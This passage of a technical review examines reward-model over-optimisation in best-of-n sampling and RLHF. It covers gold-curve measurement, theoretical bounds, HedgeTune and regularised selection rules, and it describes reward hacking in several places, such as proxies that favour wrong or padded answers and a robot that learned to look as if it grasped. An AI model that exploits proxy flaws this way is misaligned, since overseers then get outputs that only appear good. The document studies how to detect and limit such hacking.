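The highest point of a noisy curve often comes before the right-hand end by chance. Gui and colleagues ran simulations with a type of proxy error that provably cannot make the gold reward fall. Five of the six curves ended in an inconclusive plateau, and their apparent peaks were sampling noise. One of their real curves, for a reward model judging mathematics answers, peaked at n = 64 and was half a percentage point lower by n = 256. But the 95% interval for the drop ran from −1.2 to 2.2 points, so the data are consistent with no fall. Gui and colleagues count a fall as real only if the whole interval is above zero, and they widen the interval to account for picking the highest of many points.

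Using the same prompts to pick the best n and to report its gold reward also inflates the result, because picking the highest score favours an n that got lucky on those prompts. Aouad and colleagues do this when they take the highest point on each curve as the peak reward. The inflation probably matters little for their main question, which is how the peak grows with the amount of training data, if it is similar for every proxy. It matters more to a developer who wants to know how much gold reward a chosen n will give. Gui and colleagues avoid it by splitting the prompts in two, choosing a limit on n with one half and testing it on the other.

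A single prompt may not show the clean rise and fall in gold score that appears in the average over many prompts. Gao and colleagues print the answers that best-of-n chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" as n increased. The proxy score climbed from −0.19 to 0.95. The gold score rose from −0.52 at n = 1 to 0.48 at n = 10 ("A sponge"), fell to −0.34 at n = 100 for an answer about tornadoes, and rose again to 0.55 at n = 30,000 for one about potholes.

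Much of that jumpiness is sampling noise, but prompts can also differ systematically. If half of them peak at n = 4 and the rest improve up to n = 1,000, the average may look flat, and no single n suits both halves. Curves for individual prompts are too noisy to fix this, so it is more practical to plot a separate curve for each type of task. Separating tasks mattered in the public data that Gui and colleagues analysed, because all the clear failures were in programming.

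### Choosing a gold measure

Even a perfectly estimated curve is only as good as its gold measure. The main options for that measure differ in cost, noise, and how likely they are to share the proxy's errors.

| Gold measure | Cost | Noise | Risk of sharing the proxy's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger reward model | Low once trained | Almost none on rescoring | High if both learned from similar preferences |
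| Human raters | High | High | Moderate, since proxies learn from people's choices |
| Hidden tests | Low to run, higher to write | Low | Low to moderate, depending on gaps in the tests |
| Exact answers | Very low | Very low | Low for the answer itself |
| Language model as judge | Low to moderate | Moderate | High |

Researchers use a larger reward model in two ways. In one, used by Gao and colleagues and by Aouad and colleagues, the gold model also produces the preferences on which the proxies train. Its scores are correct by definition, so the curves measure how badly a proxy imitates it. The experiment is clean, but any flaw in the gold model counts as quality. In the riddle, for example, the gold model scored the pothole answer higher than "A sponge". Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models correlate substantially with each other, so such results may not carry over to human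 preferences.

*WebGPT* trained a second reward model, the validation model, on a separate part of the human comparisons. It used this model as a stand-in for human judgement to score the answers that the original reward model selected. The validation model predicted human preferences well up to n = 64, but *WebGPT* expected its scores to become too high at larger n, because strong enough selection would eventually exploit the validation model's errors as well.

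Human ratings come closest to measuring what developers usually want, but they require many comparisons. Estimating a preference rate to within two percentage points takes about 2,400 independent comparisons for each value of n. Few projects could pay people to rate a million responses, so they are likely to rate only the winners at a few values of n, which gives up most of the efficiency of the subset estimator. Raters can also reward behaviour that only looks right. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A reward model trained on such judgements would learn the same mistake, and further ratings of the same kind would confirm it.

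Exact answers and hidden tests are the safest choice where they exist, because they don't depend on anyone's impression of a response. However, a mathematics answer can be correct despite faulty reasoning, and a program can pass every hidden test and still fail on a case that neither those tests nor the proxy's cover. Neither measure is much help with advice or essays.

That leaves many researchers with a language model as judge, and adding more judges helps only so much because their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. Together, the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, which matches the design-effect formula, 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors overlap more between accurate models and between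 models from the same developer. Choosing a judge from a different developer than the proxy's is therefore sensible, but it doesn't guarantee independent errors, since Hossain and colleagues found even stronger dependence among accurate frontier models, including those from different companies. Spending more on the judge may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper specialised grader, even when set to high effort.

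### Why a shared error hides over-optimisation

If the gold measure and the proxy have an error in common, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for that error, and the gold measure counts it as quality:

change in measured gold = change in true quality + change in shared error

The measured gold reward keeps rising as long as the shared error grows faster than true quality falls. If the gold scores given earlier for the four responses are their true quality, the top-ranked response deserves only 0.4 because it is padded with irrelevant detail. A judge that rewards padding as much as the proxy does might instead give it 1.0. The measured gold reward would then be 0.65, 0.88, 0.98 and 1.00 for n = 1 to 4, rising throughout even though true quality peaks at n = 2.

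Collecting more prompts and responses would not reveal the problem, because it would narrow the interval around the wrong curve. Combining several reward models has the same weakness. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that such ensembles resist reward hacking better than single models, but remain vulnerable when all their members make similar errors.

A measured fall in the gold score is stronger evidence than a measured rise, because a rise can be false if the judge and the proxy merely share an error, and models trained on similar data tend to share errors. A fall can also be false, but only if the judge makes an error that works against the proxy, such as penalising useful detail that the proxy rightly rewards.

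Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate the judges are and to find the mistakes they share. For over-optimisation, many of those examples should be winners at the largest n, because a judge can be accurate on ordinary responses and wrong about the few that the proxy ranks highest. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly argues that guarantees must concern the response that the proxy selects and the quality lost by selecting it. Even a few dozen careful human checks of these winners could expose a shared error that the judges had missed across a very large number of automatic scores.

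## What theory says about when the gold reward falls

Some errors in a proxy only slow the rise of the gold reward, while others eventually make it fall. Theoretical results can be used to distinguish the two kinds, given assumptions about how the errors behave. A researcher can check most of these assumptions, at least roughly, using a stored pool of responses that each have a proxy score and a gold score.

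### Why independent noise is not enough

Take the simplest case of regressional Goodhart again, with the proxy P equal to the gold reward X plus independent normal noise Z. To see why the gold reward never falls, measure both rewards from their averages and split the gold reward in two:

X = aP + remainder, where a = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

This value of a makes the remainder uncorrelated with P. Jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, so selecting responses by proxy score leaves the remainder at zero on average. The gold gain is therefore a times the proxy gain, however strong the selection is.

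Suppose X and Z both have a variance of 1, so that a is 1/2 and P has a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-100 raises the proxy reward by about 3.5 points and the gold reward by about 1.8. Best-of-10,000 raises them by about 5.4 and 2.7. The gap between the two gains has grown from 1.8 points to 2.7, but the gold reward is still rising. With a noisier proxy it would rise more slowly, but it would still rise, because a is always positive.

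If the proxy score P is the gold reward X plus normal noise Z that is independent of X, the expected gold reward never falls as the proxy score rises. Its slope at P = p is Var(X given P = p) / Var(Z), which can't be negative. This holds even if the gold reward isn't normally distributed.

One can check the model on a pool by sorting the responses to each prompt into bands by proxy score and plotting the average gold score of each band. If X and Z are normal, the points should lie on a straight line with slope a, and the gold scores should be equally scattered in every band. If the line bends downwards at high proxy scores, the model fails for the responses that optimisation favours.

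Other kinds of independent noise can make the gold reward fall from a peak, but never below its starting value. Best-of-n and exponential tilting both give more weight to responses with higher proxy scores. If the error is independent of quality, better responses get higher proxy scores on average, so neither method can favour worse ones overall. A gold curve that ends clearly below its starting value is therefore evidence that the proxy's errors depend on quality.

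### Heavy-tailed error

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study how often a proxy makes very large errors. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. They show that if the error is heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no better than the reference policy, even with a KL penalty.

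For example, suppose the error is independent of quality and exceeds x points with probability 1/x². An error above 10,000 points then occurs once in 100 million responses. If the policy is changed to write such a response 1% of the time and otherwise behave as before, the average proxy reward rises by about 200 points and the gold reward doesn't change. The KL divergence from the original policy is 0.13 nats, less than that of best-of-2. If the error instead exceeded x with probability e⁻ˣ, the same change would raise the proxy reward by about 100 points, but the KL divergence would be about 100 nats, so even a modest KL penalty would outweigh the gain.

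When the error is heavy-tailed, best-of-n raises the gold reward at first. At very large n, the response is usually selected because its error is enormous. That error carries no information about quality, so the gold reward falls back towards the reference policy's average.

A simple check for heavy tails takes the errors in the pool, meaning proxy minus gold on a common scale, and calculates how far those above a chosen threshold exceed it on average. As the threshold rises, this average excess shrinks for normal errors, stays level for exponential ones and grows for heavy-tailed ones. The check is weak in the far tail because 10,000 responses include only ten beyond the 99.9th percentile. Kwa and colleagues adapted a discrete optimisation method to measure the tails of reward models, and found them consistent with light-tailed error. They warn that future sources of reward may differ, since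 heavy tails are common in practice.

Kwa and colleagues show that when the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, the optimal policy reaches arbitrarily high quality as the KL penalty weakens. If the error depends on quality, the gold reward can fall even when the error is light-tailed. For example, an error that never exceeds one point is light-tailed, but the gold reward will still fall if the proxy adds that point to the worst responses and so ranks them highest.

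### Errors on rare responses

A reward model can be accurate on ordinary responses but wrong about a few rare ones that it scores very highly. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures a reward model's accuracy by ε², the mean squared difference between proxy and gold rewards over the reference policy's responses to a prompt. Because ε² is an average, it doesn't show which responses the reward model gets wrong.

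Suppose two reward models score responses from 0 to 1 and both have ε = 0.01. Model A is off by 0.01 on every response. Model B is perfect except on one response in 10,000, which is worthless but gets the highest score. The response model A selects has a gold reward at most 0.02 below that of the best candidate. With model B, best-of-100 returns a worthless response 1% of the time, and best-of-10,000 does so 63% of the time.

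The possible damage grows with n because best-of-n can make a response up to n times likelier. The proxy's average error over the selected responses is the reference policy's average of weight times error. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

average error after selection ≤ √(n × ε²)

With ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.1 at n = 100. At n = 10,000 it is 1, which is the whole reward scale. Model B comes fairly close to this limit at n = 10,000, but model A never does.

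A researcher can distinguish the two cases by calculating the squared error separately for the top 10%, 1% and 0.1% of responses by proxy score. If the error grows towards the top, the gold reward may fall, but this growth shows up only if the pool contains the bad responses.

Huang and colleagues found such a failure on school mathematics problems when they selected answers with OASST, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters. As n grew, accuracy first improved and then declined. With the small model Phi-3-Mini as the reference policy, best-of-8,192 ended 5.6% below the reference policy's accuracy, with a reported margin of 1.1. Independent noise can't push accuracy below its starting value, however heavy its tail, so OASST must have preferred wrong answers among those it scored highest.

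### Whether the curve turns only once

Khalaf and colleagues study what shape the gold curve can take for selection methods with a parameter, such as n, that raises both proxy reward and KL divergence as it increases. They say *inference-time reward hacking* occurs if, above some value of the parameter, the gold reward is always lower than at that value while the proxy reward and the divergence keep rising. They call the largest such value the *hacking threshold*. Because this definition requires the gold reward to fall, it describes over-optimisation, not a gap between proxy and gold reward.

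They claim that the gold reward changes direction at most once if three conditions hold. First, the gold reward must be bounded. Second, for any two settings of the parameter, the ratio of a response's probability under the stronger setting to its probability under the weaker one must increase with proxy score. Third, the rate at which the logarithm of a response's probability changes with the parameter must also increase with proxy score. If u is again a response's rank among the reference policy's samples, from 0 to 1, then for best-of-n the ratio between n₂ and a smaller n₁ is (n₂/n₁) × u^(n₂ − n₁), and the rate is 1/n + ln u. Both increase with u, so best-of-n meets the second and third conditions.

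That would leave four possible shapes for the gold reward: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise (which they call "reward grokking"), and decline from the start.

Their illustration has the second shape. The gold reward of a response is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), so it rises with proxy rank up to the top 8% of responses, then falls to zero at the highest rank. Scaled so that the best response has a gold reward of 1, the average is 0.19 for a single sample, 0.68 for best-of-12, 0.27 for best-of-100 and 0.03 for best-of-1,000.

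But the theorem is too broad as stated, because a bounded gold reward can turn more than once. Suppose a response's gold reward is u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰, which always lies between 0 and 1. The average under best-of-n is

n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 10) + n/(n + 100)

This rises from 0.42 at n = 1 to 0.55 at n = 4, falls to 0.45 at n = 26, then rises again to 0.92 by n = 1,000. The proof wrongly applies a result about the sign changes of a fixed function to a function that changes with n.

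If the average gold reward rises with proxy rank to a single peak and then falls, the best-of-n curve has at most one peak. The plot of gold score by proxy band that tests the noise model also tests this condition. If the condition fails, neither a fall nor a rise in gold reward at moderate n proves that the trend will continue.

### Locating the peak with HedgeTune

HedgeTune is Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm for finding the hacking threshold. For best-of-n it works as follows:

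1. Collect responses with both proxy and gold scores.
2. Replace each proxy score with its rank u, between 0 and 1.
3. Calculate how the average gold reward would change with a small increase in n, by summing gold score × (1/n + ln u) × n × uⁿ⁻¹ over the responses.
4. Find the n at which this sum is zero, using a standard root-finding method, and round it to a whole number.

The factor 1/n + ln u is positive for high-ranked responses and negative for the rest. The sum is zero when the responses that gain probability are, on average, as good as those that lose it. In the example with u¹²(1 − u), this happens at n = 12.5, and best-of-12 and best-of-13 do equally well.

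As β decreases, the tilted policy's gold reward rises as long as gold and proxy scores are positively correlated among its responses, and falls once the correlation turns negative. Researchers can estimate this correlation from a stored pool by weighting the responses with the tilting weights. The unweighted correlation can have the wrong sign, because the scores can be positively correlated over the whole pool but negatively correlated among the heavily weighted responses.

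HedgeTune needs gold scores but not the model's probabilities. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting the scores once, from a language-model judge or a stronger, more expensive reward model. Anyone who has those scores for a pool can already calculate the gold reward at every n by averaging over subsets, then read off the peak, so HedgeTune adds little to an ordinary best-of-n measurement. It is also riskier when the curve turns twice. In the example above, a root-finder could stop at n = 26, the bottom of the dip.

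Khalaf and colleagues first tested HedgeTune on a flaw they had deliberately added to the proxy. A 1.4-billion-parameter model wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, and they reversed the proxy's ranking of the top-scoring ones. HedgeTune found the n at which best-of-n's gold reward peaked. Even when only the top 5% of summaries had misleading scores, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen β gave about 10% more gold reward than ordinary best-of-n for n of about 50 or more. This shows that HedgeTune works when the flaw has a simple shape and gold scores are plentiful.

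A more realistic test used 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, with an established reward model as gold. Khalaf and colleagues trained small proxies on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels corrupted. Gold reward fell more when labels were corrupted and when there was less training data. Optimising against some proxies lowered the gold reward from the start, so the best choice in those cases is not to optimise at all. With others, the gold reward declined or plateaued, then rose late. Khalaf and colleagues describe finding good parameter values by ordinary search in this setting. They also report that the single-peak guarantee doesn't cover soft best-of-n, where simple versions of HedgeTune became numerically unstable.

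### Whether best-of-n is a sound optimiser

The square-root bound shows that a large n is risky, but a small n may miss the best responses. Huang and colleagues ask how well best-of-n can do when n balances these problems. They measure its *regret*, which is how far its average gold reward falls below that of some better policy.

Regret depends on how readily the reference policy produces good responses. Huang and colleagues describe this by a coverage coefficient C. To calculate it, take each response that the better policy writes, find how many times likelier it is under that policy than under the reference policy, and average. If the better policy picks evenly from the best tenth of the reference policy's output, C is 10. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound for best-of-n is

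regret ≤ C/n + √(n × ε²)

The term C/n accounts for the regret from drawing too few samples, and the square root accounts for the regret from trusting the proxy too much. Their total is smallest when n is about (C/ε)^(2/3), which gives a regret of about (Cε²)^(1/3). No method that only samples and scores responses can guarantee a regret much below √(Cε²). With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the best n is about 100 and guarantees a regret of about 0.1, whereas the theoretical limit is 0.03. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which best-of-n does no better than about (Cε²)^(1/3) for any n, so a better proof can't close the gap.

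They find an important exception, which is that best-of-n comes close to the limit if no response is much more than C times as likely under the better policy as under the reference policy. This condition holds when the gold reward is pass or fail and the better policy picks evenly among the correct answers.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-N by measuring success as the win rate against an ordinary sample, judged by gold scores, instead of average gold reward. They also replace squared error with pairwise error, the share of pairs of ordinary responses that the proxy and gold rewards rank differently. A pair that is tied under only one of the two rewards counts as half.

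| | Average-reward analysis | Win-rate analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Success | High average gold score | Often beating an ordinary sample |
| Proxy accuracy | Mean squared error | Share of pairs ranked differently |
| Best-of-n with the best n | Suboptimal in general, near-optimal for pass-or-fail rewards | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
| Best-of-n with n too large | Gold reward can fall | Win rate can fall |

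Sriraman and Block argue that squared error is a strange way to judge a proxy used in best-of-n, because doubling every proxy score changes the squared error but not which response best-of-n selects. Developers also usually train reward models on comparisons, so the data may show only how the gold reward ranks responses, not how large it is. The argument is a good one for tasks such as dialogue or creative writing, where "twice as good" has no clear meaning.

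Their bound has the same structure as the earlier one. The loss from trusting the proxy is about n times the pairwise error, ignoring a logarithm. The loss from having too few samples is the part of the better policy's probability that exceeds roughly n times the reference policy's. For model B above, the pairwise error is about 0.0002, so n times the error is 2% at n = 100, close to the real failure rate of 1%.

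The two analyses don't contradict each other, because a win rate counts every loss equally while an average also reflects how bad each loss was. Suppose that at some large n the selected answer is better than any ordinary one by 0.1 points 95% of the time, and worse by 10 points the other 5%. Its win rate is 95%, but the average gold reward has fallen by about 0.4. Sriraman and Block prove that, with unbounded rewards, a tiny pairwise error can accompany an arbitrarily large loss of average reward. When the rare failures are dangerous, the average is the safer measure.

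### Methods that limit the damage

Both papers propose ways to draw more samples without optimising harder. Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, weights each response by

(proxy score − λ) / β

or by zero if its score is below λ. It chooses λ so that the weights average 1 over a sample of responses, then draws responses and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. With equal numbers of responses scoring 0, 0.5 and 1 and β = 0.5, λ is 0 and the weights are 0, 1 and 2. The method then returns a top-scoring response two-thirds of the time, and drawing more samples doesn't change that share. For rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible weight is roughly 1/β, however large n is. With the right β, the regret matches the theoretical limit of √(Cε²).

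In the paper's experiments on mathematics and chemistry questions with Phi-3-Mini, this method beat best-of-8,192 in eight of twelve combinations of task and reward model, though many differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also used the best β for the new method but fixed n at 8,192 for best-of-n, even though a sensible developer would have reduced n when accuracy fell. Sriraman and Block interpret the paper's results as mostly favouring best-of-n when n is well chosen.

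Their own, simpler variant ranks the N samples by proxy score, keeps the top N/M and returns one of them at random. No response becomes more than about M times as likely as it was before selection, so the loss from trusting the proxy is at most M times the pairwise error. They prove that, for win rate, this variant is as good as well-tuned best-of-n, and that InferenceTimePessimism can be worse by an arbitrarily large factor. Their paper contains no experiments, so it is unclear how much the advantage matters with real reward models.

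Soft best-of-n also limits how much likelier a response can become. With proxy scores between 0 and 1, the increase is never more than n or e^(1/β), whichever is smaller. Together with the square-root argument, this gives a regret bound for large n:

regret ≤ β × KL(better policy from reference) + √(Cε²) + √(e^(1/β) × ε²)

The KL term accounts for the loss from optimising the proxy too gently. It arises because the tilted policy maximises proxy reward minus β times KL. The two square roots account for the proxy's errors on the better policy's responses and on the tilted policy's own. A finite n adds a sampling term that vanishes as n grows.

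At β = 0.2, e^(1/β) is 148, so increasing n beyond a few hundred adds little risk. At β = 0.1 it is about 22,000, and the bound offers hardly any protection unless the proxy is extremely accurate. Smoothing therefore helps only if β is matched to the proxy's quality. Huang and colleagues point out that KL-regularised policies can fail to reach the √(Cε²) limit whatever the value of β.

### Using best-of-n to measure

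A developer who uses best-of-n to answer users wants a method that stays safe at large n, but a researcher who uses it to test a proxy wants to see the damage that such a method would prevent. Plain best-of-n or tilting is therefore the right tool for the test. On the school mathematics problems, with OASST as the proxy, InferenceTimePessimism left Phi-3-Mini's accuracy 0.9% above the reference policy's, while best-of-8,192 showed that OASST's top choices were worse than random ones.

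The suboptimality result means that the peak gold reward under best-of-n is a poor estimate of the best that the proxy can achieve, particularly when gold scores vary widely and are not just pass or fail. If the peak is low, another method might reach a higher gold reward with the same proxy and reference policy.

The win-rate result is a reason to calculate two gold curves from the pool, one for the average gold score and one for the win rate. If the average falls while the win rate holds steady, the proxy is probably selecting a few very bad responses, which a reader can look for among the winners. If both fall, the problem is more widespread. A win rate against another model needs extra care, because Sriraman and Block's bound then worsens in proportion to how much more likely any response is under that model than under the reference policy.

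These bounds can't predict the n at which a particular proxy will fail, because they describe the worst case and leave out constants. Two proxies with the same ε can behave as differently as models A and B. A measured curve is more informative, but only up to the largest n it covers. It can't simply be extended to training, because the tilted policy can make a response up to e^(1/β) times likelier, which for a small β far exceeds any practical n.

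## Experiments in which a larger reward model stands in for the truth

Several later studies of over-optimisation use a design from Gao and colleagues, in which small proxy reward models are trained on preference labels from a large gold model. Gold scores are cheap, so researchers can measure the gold curve at values of n that would be far too expensive with human raters.

### The original experiment

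The gold model had 6 billion parameters. OpenAI had trained it on human comparisons for InstructGPT, an early version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. The best-of-n experiment had four steps:

1. A policy wrote pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions, and the gold model scored them. The response with the higher score counted as preferred, which produced 100,000 comparisons.
2. Proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters learned from 90,000 of the comparisons. The other 10,000 served as a test set.
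3. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters wrote many responses to each prompt, and best-of-n picked the one that the proxy scored highest.
4. The gold model scored the winner.

The larger reward model's labels are cleaner than human ones because the higher-scoring response was always labelled as better, however small its lead, whereas people often disagree about similar answers. Gao and colleagues also tried drawing the labels at random, but the results were noisier. They left out two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters because these did little better than guessing.

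### A formula for the gold curve

As n grew, the gold reward rose and later fell. A short formula fitted these curves well (reinforcement learning needed a different one):

R = d × (α − β × d), where d = √KL

R is the gain in gold reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, the best of n samples lies about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average, and the KL divergence grows roughly as ln n. Defining d as the square root of the KL divergence therefore makes the gain from selecting on a perfect measure nearly linear in d.

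The coefficient α is the initial slope of the gold curve, and β determines how quickly that slope shrinks. The gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), after a gain of α²/(4β), and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) Since KL is the square of d, losing the whole gain takes four times as many nats as reaching the peak.

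With made-up values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at a gain of 0.8 when d = 2, which is 4 nats or about best-of-147. The gain falls to 0.76 at n = 1,000 and 0.53 at n = 60,000. It reaches zero only at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples per prompt. Someone who stopped at n = 1,000 would see a 5% drop from the peak and could easily mistake it for noise.

Gao and colleagues connect the two coefficients to the kinds of Goodhart effect described earlier. The proxy reward also rises roughly linearly with d, so the difference between its slope and α indicates how much selection is wasted on noise, which is the regressional effect. They attribute β mostly to the extremal effect. But the curve alone can't identify the cause, because it would bend the same way whatever made the proxy rank bad responses highest.

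The formula also can't hold for arbitrarily large n. It predicts a loss of gold reward that grows without limit, but with a very large n, best-of-n returns the response that the proxy ranks highest, which has a finite gold reward.

Gao and colleagues tested the formula on new data. They chose it after seeing results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and only then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). Curves fitted to the earlier range predicted the new results well, though the paper shows this in a plot and gives no figure for the error. Few scaling laws are tested this way, and the result is good evidence that the shape is real. However, the test extended the curve by only about 30%, because taking sixty times as many samples only moves d from 2.4 to 3.2.

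The proxy reward was harder to predict. A straight line in d didn't fit, and curves fitted at low KL underestimated the proxy reward at higher KL. The formula can therefore predict where the gold reward will peak, but researchers still have to measure the size of the proxy–gold gap.

### Proxy size, data and policy size

With the training data and the policy held fixed, α and β changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count. The gold curve bent less for larger proxies. Because the trend was smooth, results from a few small proxies could predict the peak gold reward for a larger one.

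Training proxies on more comparisons led to higher gold reward and less over-optimisation, but α and β followed no clean trend. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing, and optimising against them achieved little. The cause was a lack of distinct examples rather than too little training. On test comparisons, where guessing gives a loss of 0.693, one pass through 2,000 examples gave 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 examples gave 0.655. Larger proxies didn't need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass this threshold, which surprised Gao and colleagues because it contradicted some of their other internal findings.

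They also suspected that two proxies with the same test loss would hold up equally well under optimisation, whatever their mix of size and data. If so, developers could judge a proxy without optimising against it, which would take less compute than any best-of-n measurement. The results only weakly supported this idea. A proxy can also have a low test loss, or a low mean squared error, and still make serious errors on rare responses.

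Of the effects studied, that of policy size is the most relevant to measuring over-optimisation with little compute, because it bears on whether a small policy can stand in for a large one. Gao and colleagues optimised policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same. This suggests that researchers could use a small policy to estimate the KL divergence at which a larger one's gold reward would start to fall. The evidence is weak, however, because the experiment compared only two sizes, both tiny by current standards.

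### How the peak grows with data

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues returned to the question of data with a much larger gold model. They began with a theoretical limit on how much gold reward a given number of comparisons can buy. In their model there is a large stock of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Each response has a probability p of being a candidate answer to a given prompt. If the policy may drift by at most K nats and the preference data contain M comparisons, then

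gain in gold reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The two terms inside the minimum come from separate arguments. The first limits what any policy can gain from K nats of drift, however much it knows. A standard inequality shows that, for every positive number t,

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This matches the early part of Gao and colleagues' curve, where the gold reward rises with √KL. If the gold rewards for a prompt are normal with a standard deviation of 1, this bound also means that α can't exceed √2.

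The second term limits what can be learned from the data. M comparisons include at most 2M different responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing a response outside this set gains nothing on average. About 2pM of the included responses are candidates for the prompt. Even a policy given their exact gold rewards could do no better than pick the best one, and the best of that many normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

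With σ = 1 and p = 0.01, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, less than doubles the data limit, from 2.3 to 4.2. Aouad and colleagues show that the limit can't be made much lower. In their construction, the comparisons cover every pair among about √(2M) responses, which reveals their full ranking. For large K and M, the gain is then within a factor of about √2 of the limit. Random errors in the labels don't change the form of the result.

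The minimum can help in choosing how hard to optimise. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), further drift can't raise the limit. Ten times as many comparisons raise this threshold by at most 2.3 nats, which is also the drift best-of-n adds when n grows tenfold, so n should grow no faster than the number of comparisons. The rule doesn't give a starting value for n, because nobody can measure p directly.

The theorem limits how high the gold reward can peak, but it doesn't explain why the gold reward then falls. The proxy in the construction is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the data, so it is correct on average for whatever responses the policy selects. With such a proxy there is no proxy–gold gap, and optimising harder never lowers the gold reward. The fall must therefore come from real proxies being worse than this ideal one.

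### The test with a 70B gold model

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A 4-billion-parameter policy wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and they paired these responses to make 300 comparisons per prompt. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then optimised against each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses per prompt. For every proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any n and checked how this peak grew with M.

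For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M fitted the ten peaks with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for a line in √M and 0.571 for a line in M. The returns to data therefore diminish very fast. Exponential tilting gave almost the same figures as best-of-n.

The evidence for the square root is much weaker. A line in log M, without the root, fitted the smallest proxy almost as well (0.990), and slightly better when the labels contained random errors (0.954 against 0.951). Statistical tests did favour √log M for the two larger proxies with clean labels. The two functions are hard to tell apart because log M only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. If both curves start and end at the same points, they never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise.

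Two features of the design make the result harder to interpret. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The curve could equally reflect the benefit of more varied prompts, and collecting more comparisons on the same prompts might help less. The amount of training also grew with M, from a single update to 500.

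The test also used only responses to prompts that the proxies had not been trained on. Taken literally, the theorem implies that such responses can bring no gain, because they appear in none of the comparisons. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough stand-in for how well preferences carry over from one prompt to another. This is reasonable, but it means the experiment tests only the shape of the predicted curve, not its height. The assumption that gold rewards are normally distributed also held only approximately. On the four prompts they examined, low scores extended further below the average than high scores did above it.

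The fit is good down to 600 comparisons, so the newer proxies probably don't have the threshold that Gao and colleagues saw near 2,000. These proxies started from much stronger language models, which may need fewer examples to learn a preference. The threshold therefore probably doesn't apply to reward models in general.

Aouad and colleagues did not train any policy and left that to future work. It is still unknown whether the peak of a full reinforcement learning run grows with data in the same way.

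### Changing the selection rule

If the gold reward falls because best-of-n finds unusual responses that the proxy misjudges, penalising unusual responses should prevent the fall. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024) compared two such penalties, each with an adjustable strength β, in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling to Mitigate Reward Hacking for Language Model Alignment*.

One penalty uses KL divergence. A policy that always returns response y has a divergence of −ln π_ref(y) from the reference policy, so the rule picks the response with the highest value of

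proxy score + β × ln π_ref(y)

and thereby favours responses that the reference policy was likely to write. The other penalty measures how unusual a response's meaning is. It converts each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then picks the response with the highest value of

proxy score + β × average similarity to the sampled responses

With β = 0, both rules are ordinary best-of-n.

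Eurus, an accurate open reward model, supplied the gold scores. The three proxies were existing reward models not trained on Eurus's labels. Their rankings of 128 responses to the same prompt correlated only weakly with Eurus's, at 0.32 to 0.40 on average. On general instructions, the similarity rule achieved higher gold reward than best-of-n with both policies and all three proxies, despite lower proxy reward. The KL rule clearly beat best-of-n for one policy with two of the proxies, and otherwise did about as well.

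A follow-up, *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2025), explains why the probability of a text is a poor guide to how unusual it is. The KL penalty for 128 answers to a question about Broadway actors ranged from 627 to 5,870, with an average of 1,854. Longer answers tend to be less probable because they contain more words, and "I will" and "I'll" count as different texts although they mean the same. Such differences can easily hide any sign that an answer is exploiting the proxy.

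The success of the similarity rule fits the extremal explanation, but it may have another cause. Jinnai and colleagues point out that picking the response most similar to the others is a useful way to generate text even without a reward model. The rule may therefore work by adding a second, independent signal of quality to a weak proxy, which would help even if the proxy had no exploitable flaws. They also chose β using gold scores on separate prompts, an advantage that plain best-of-n didn't have, though about ten prompts were enough to find a good value.

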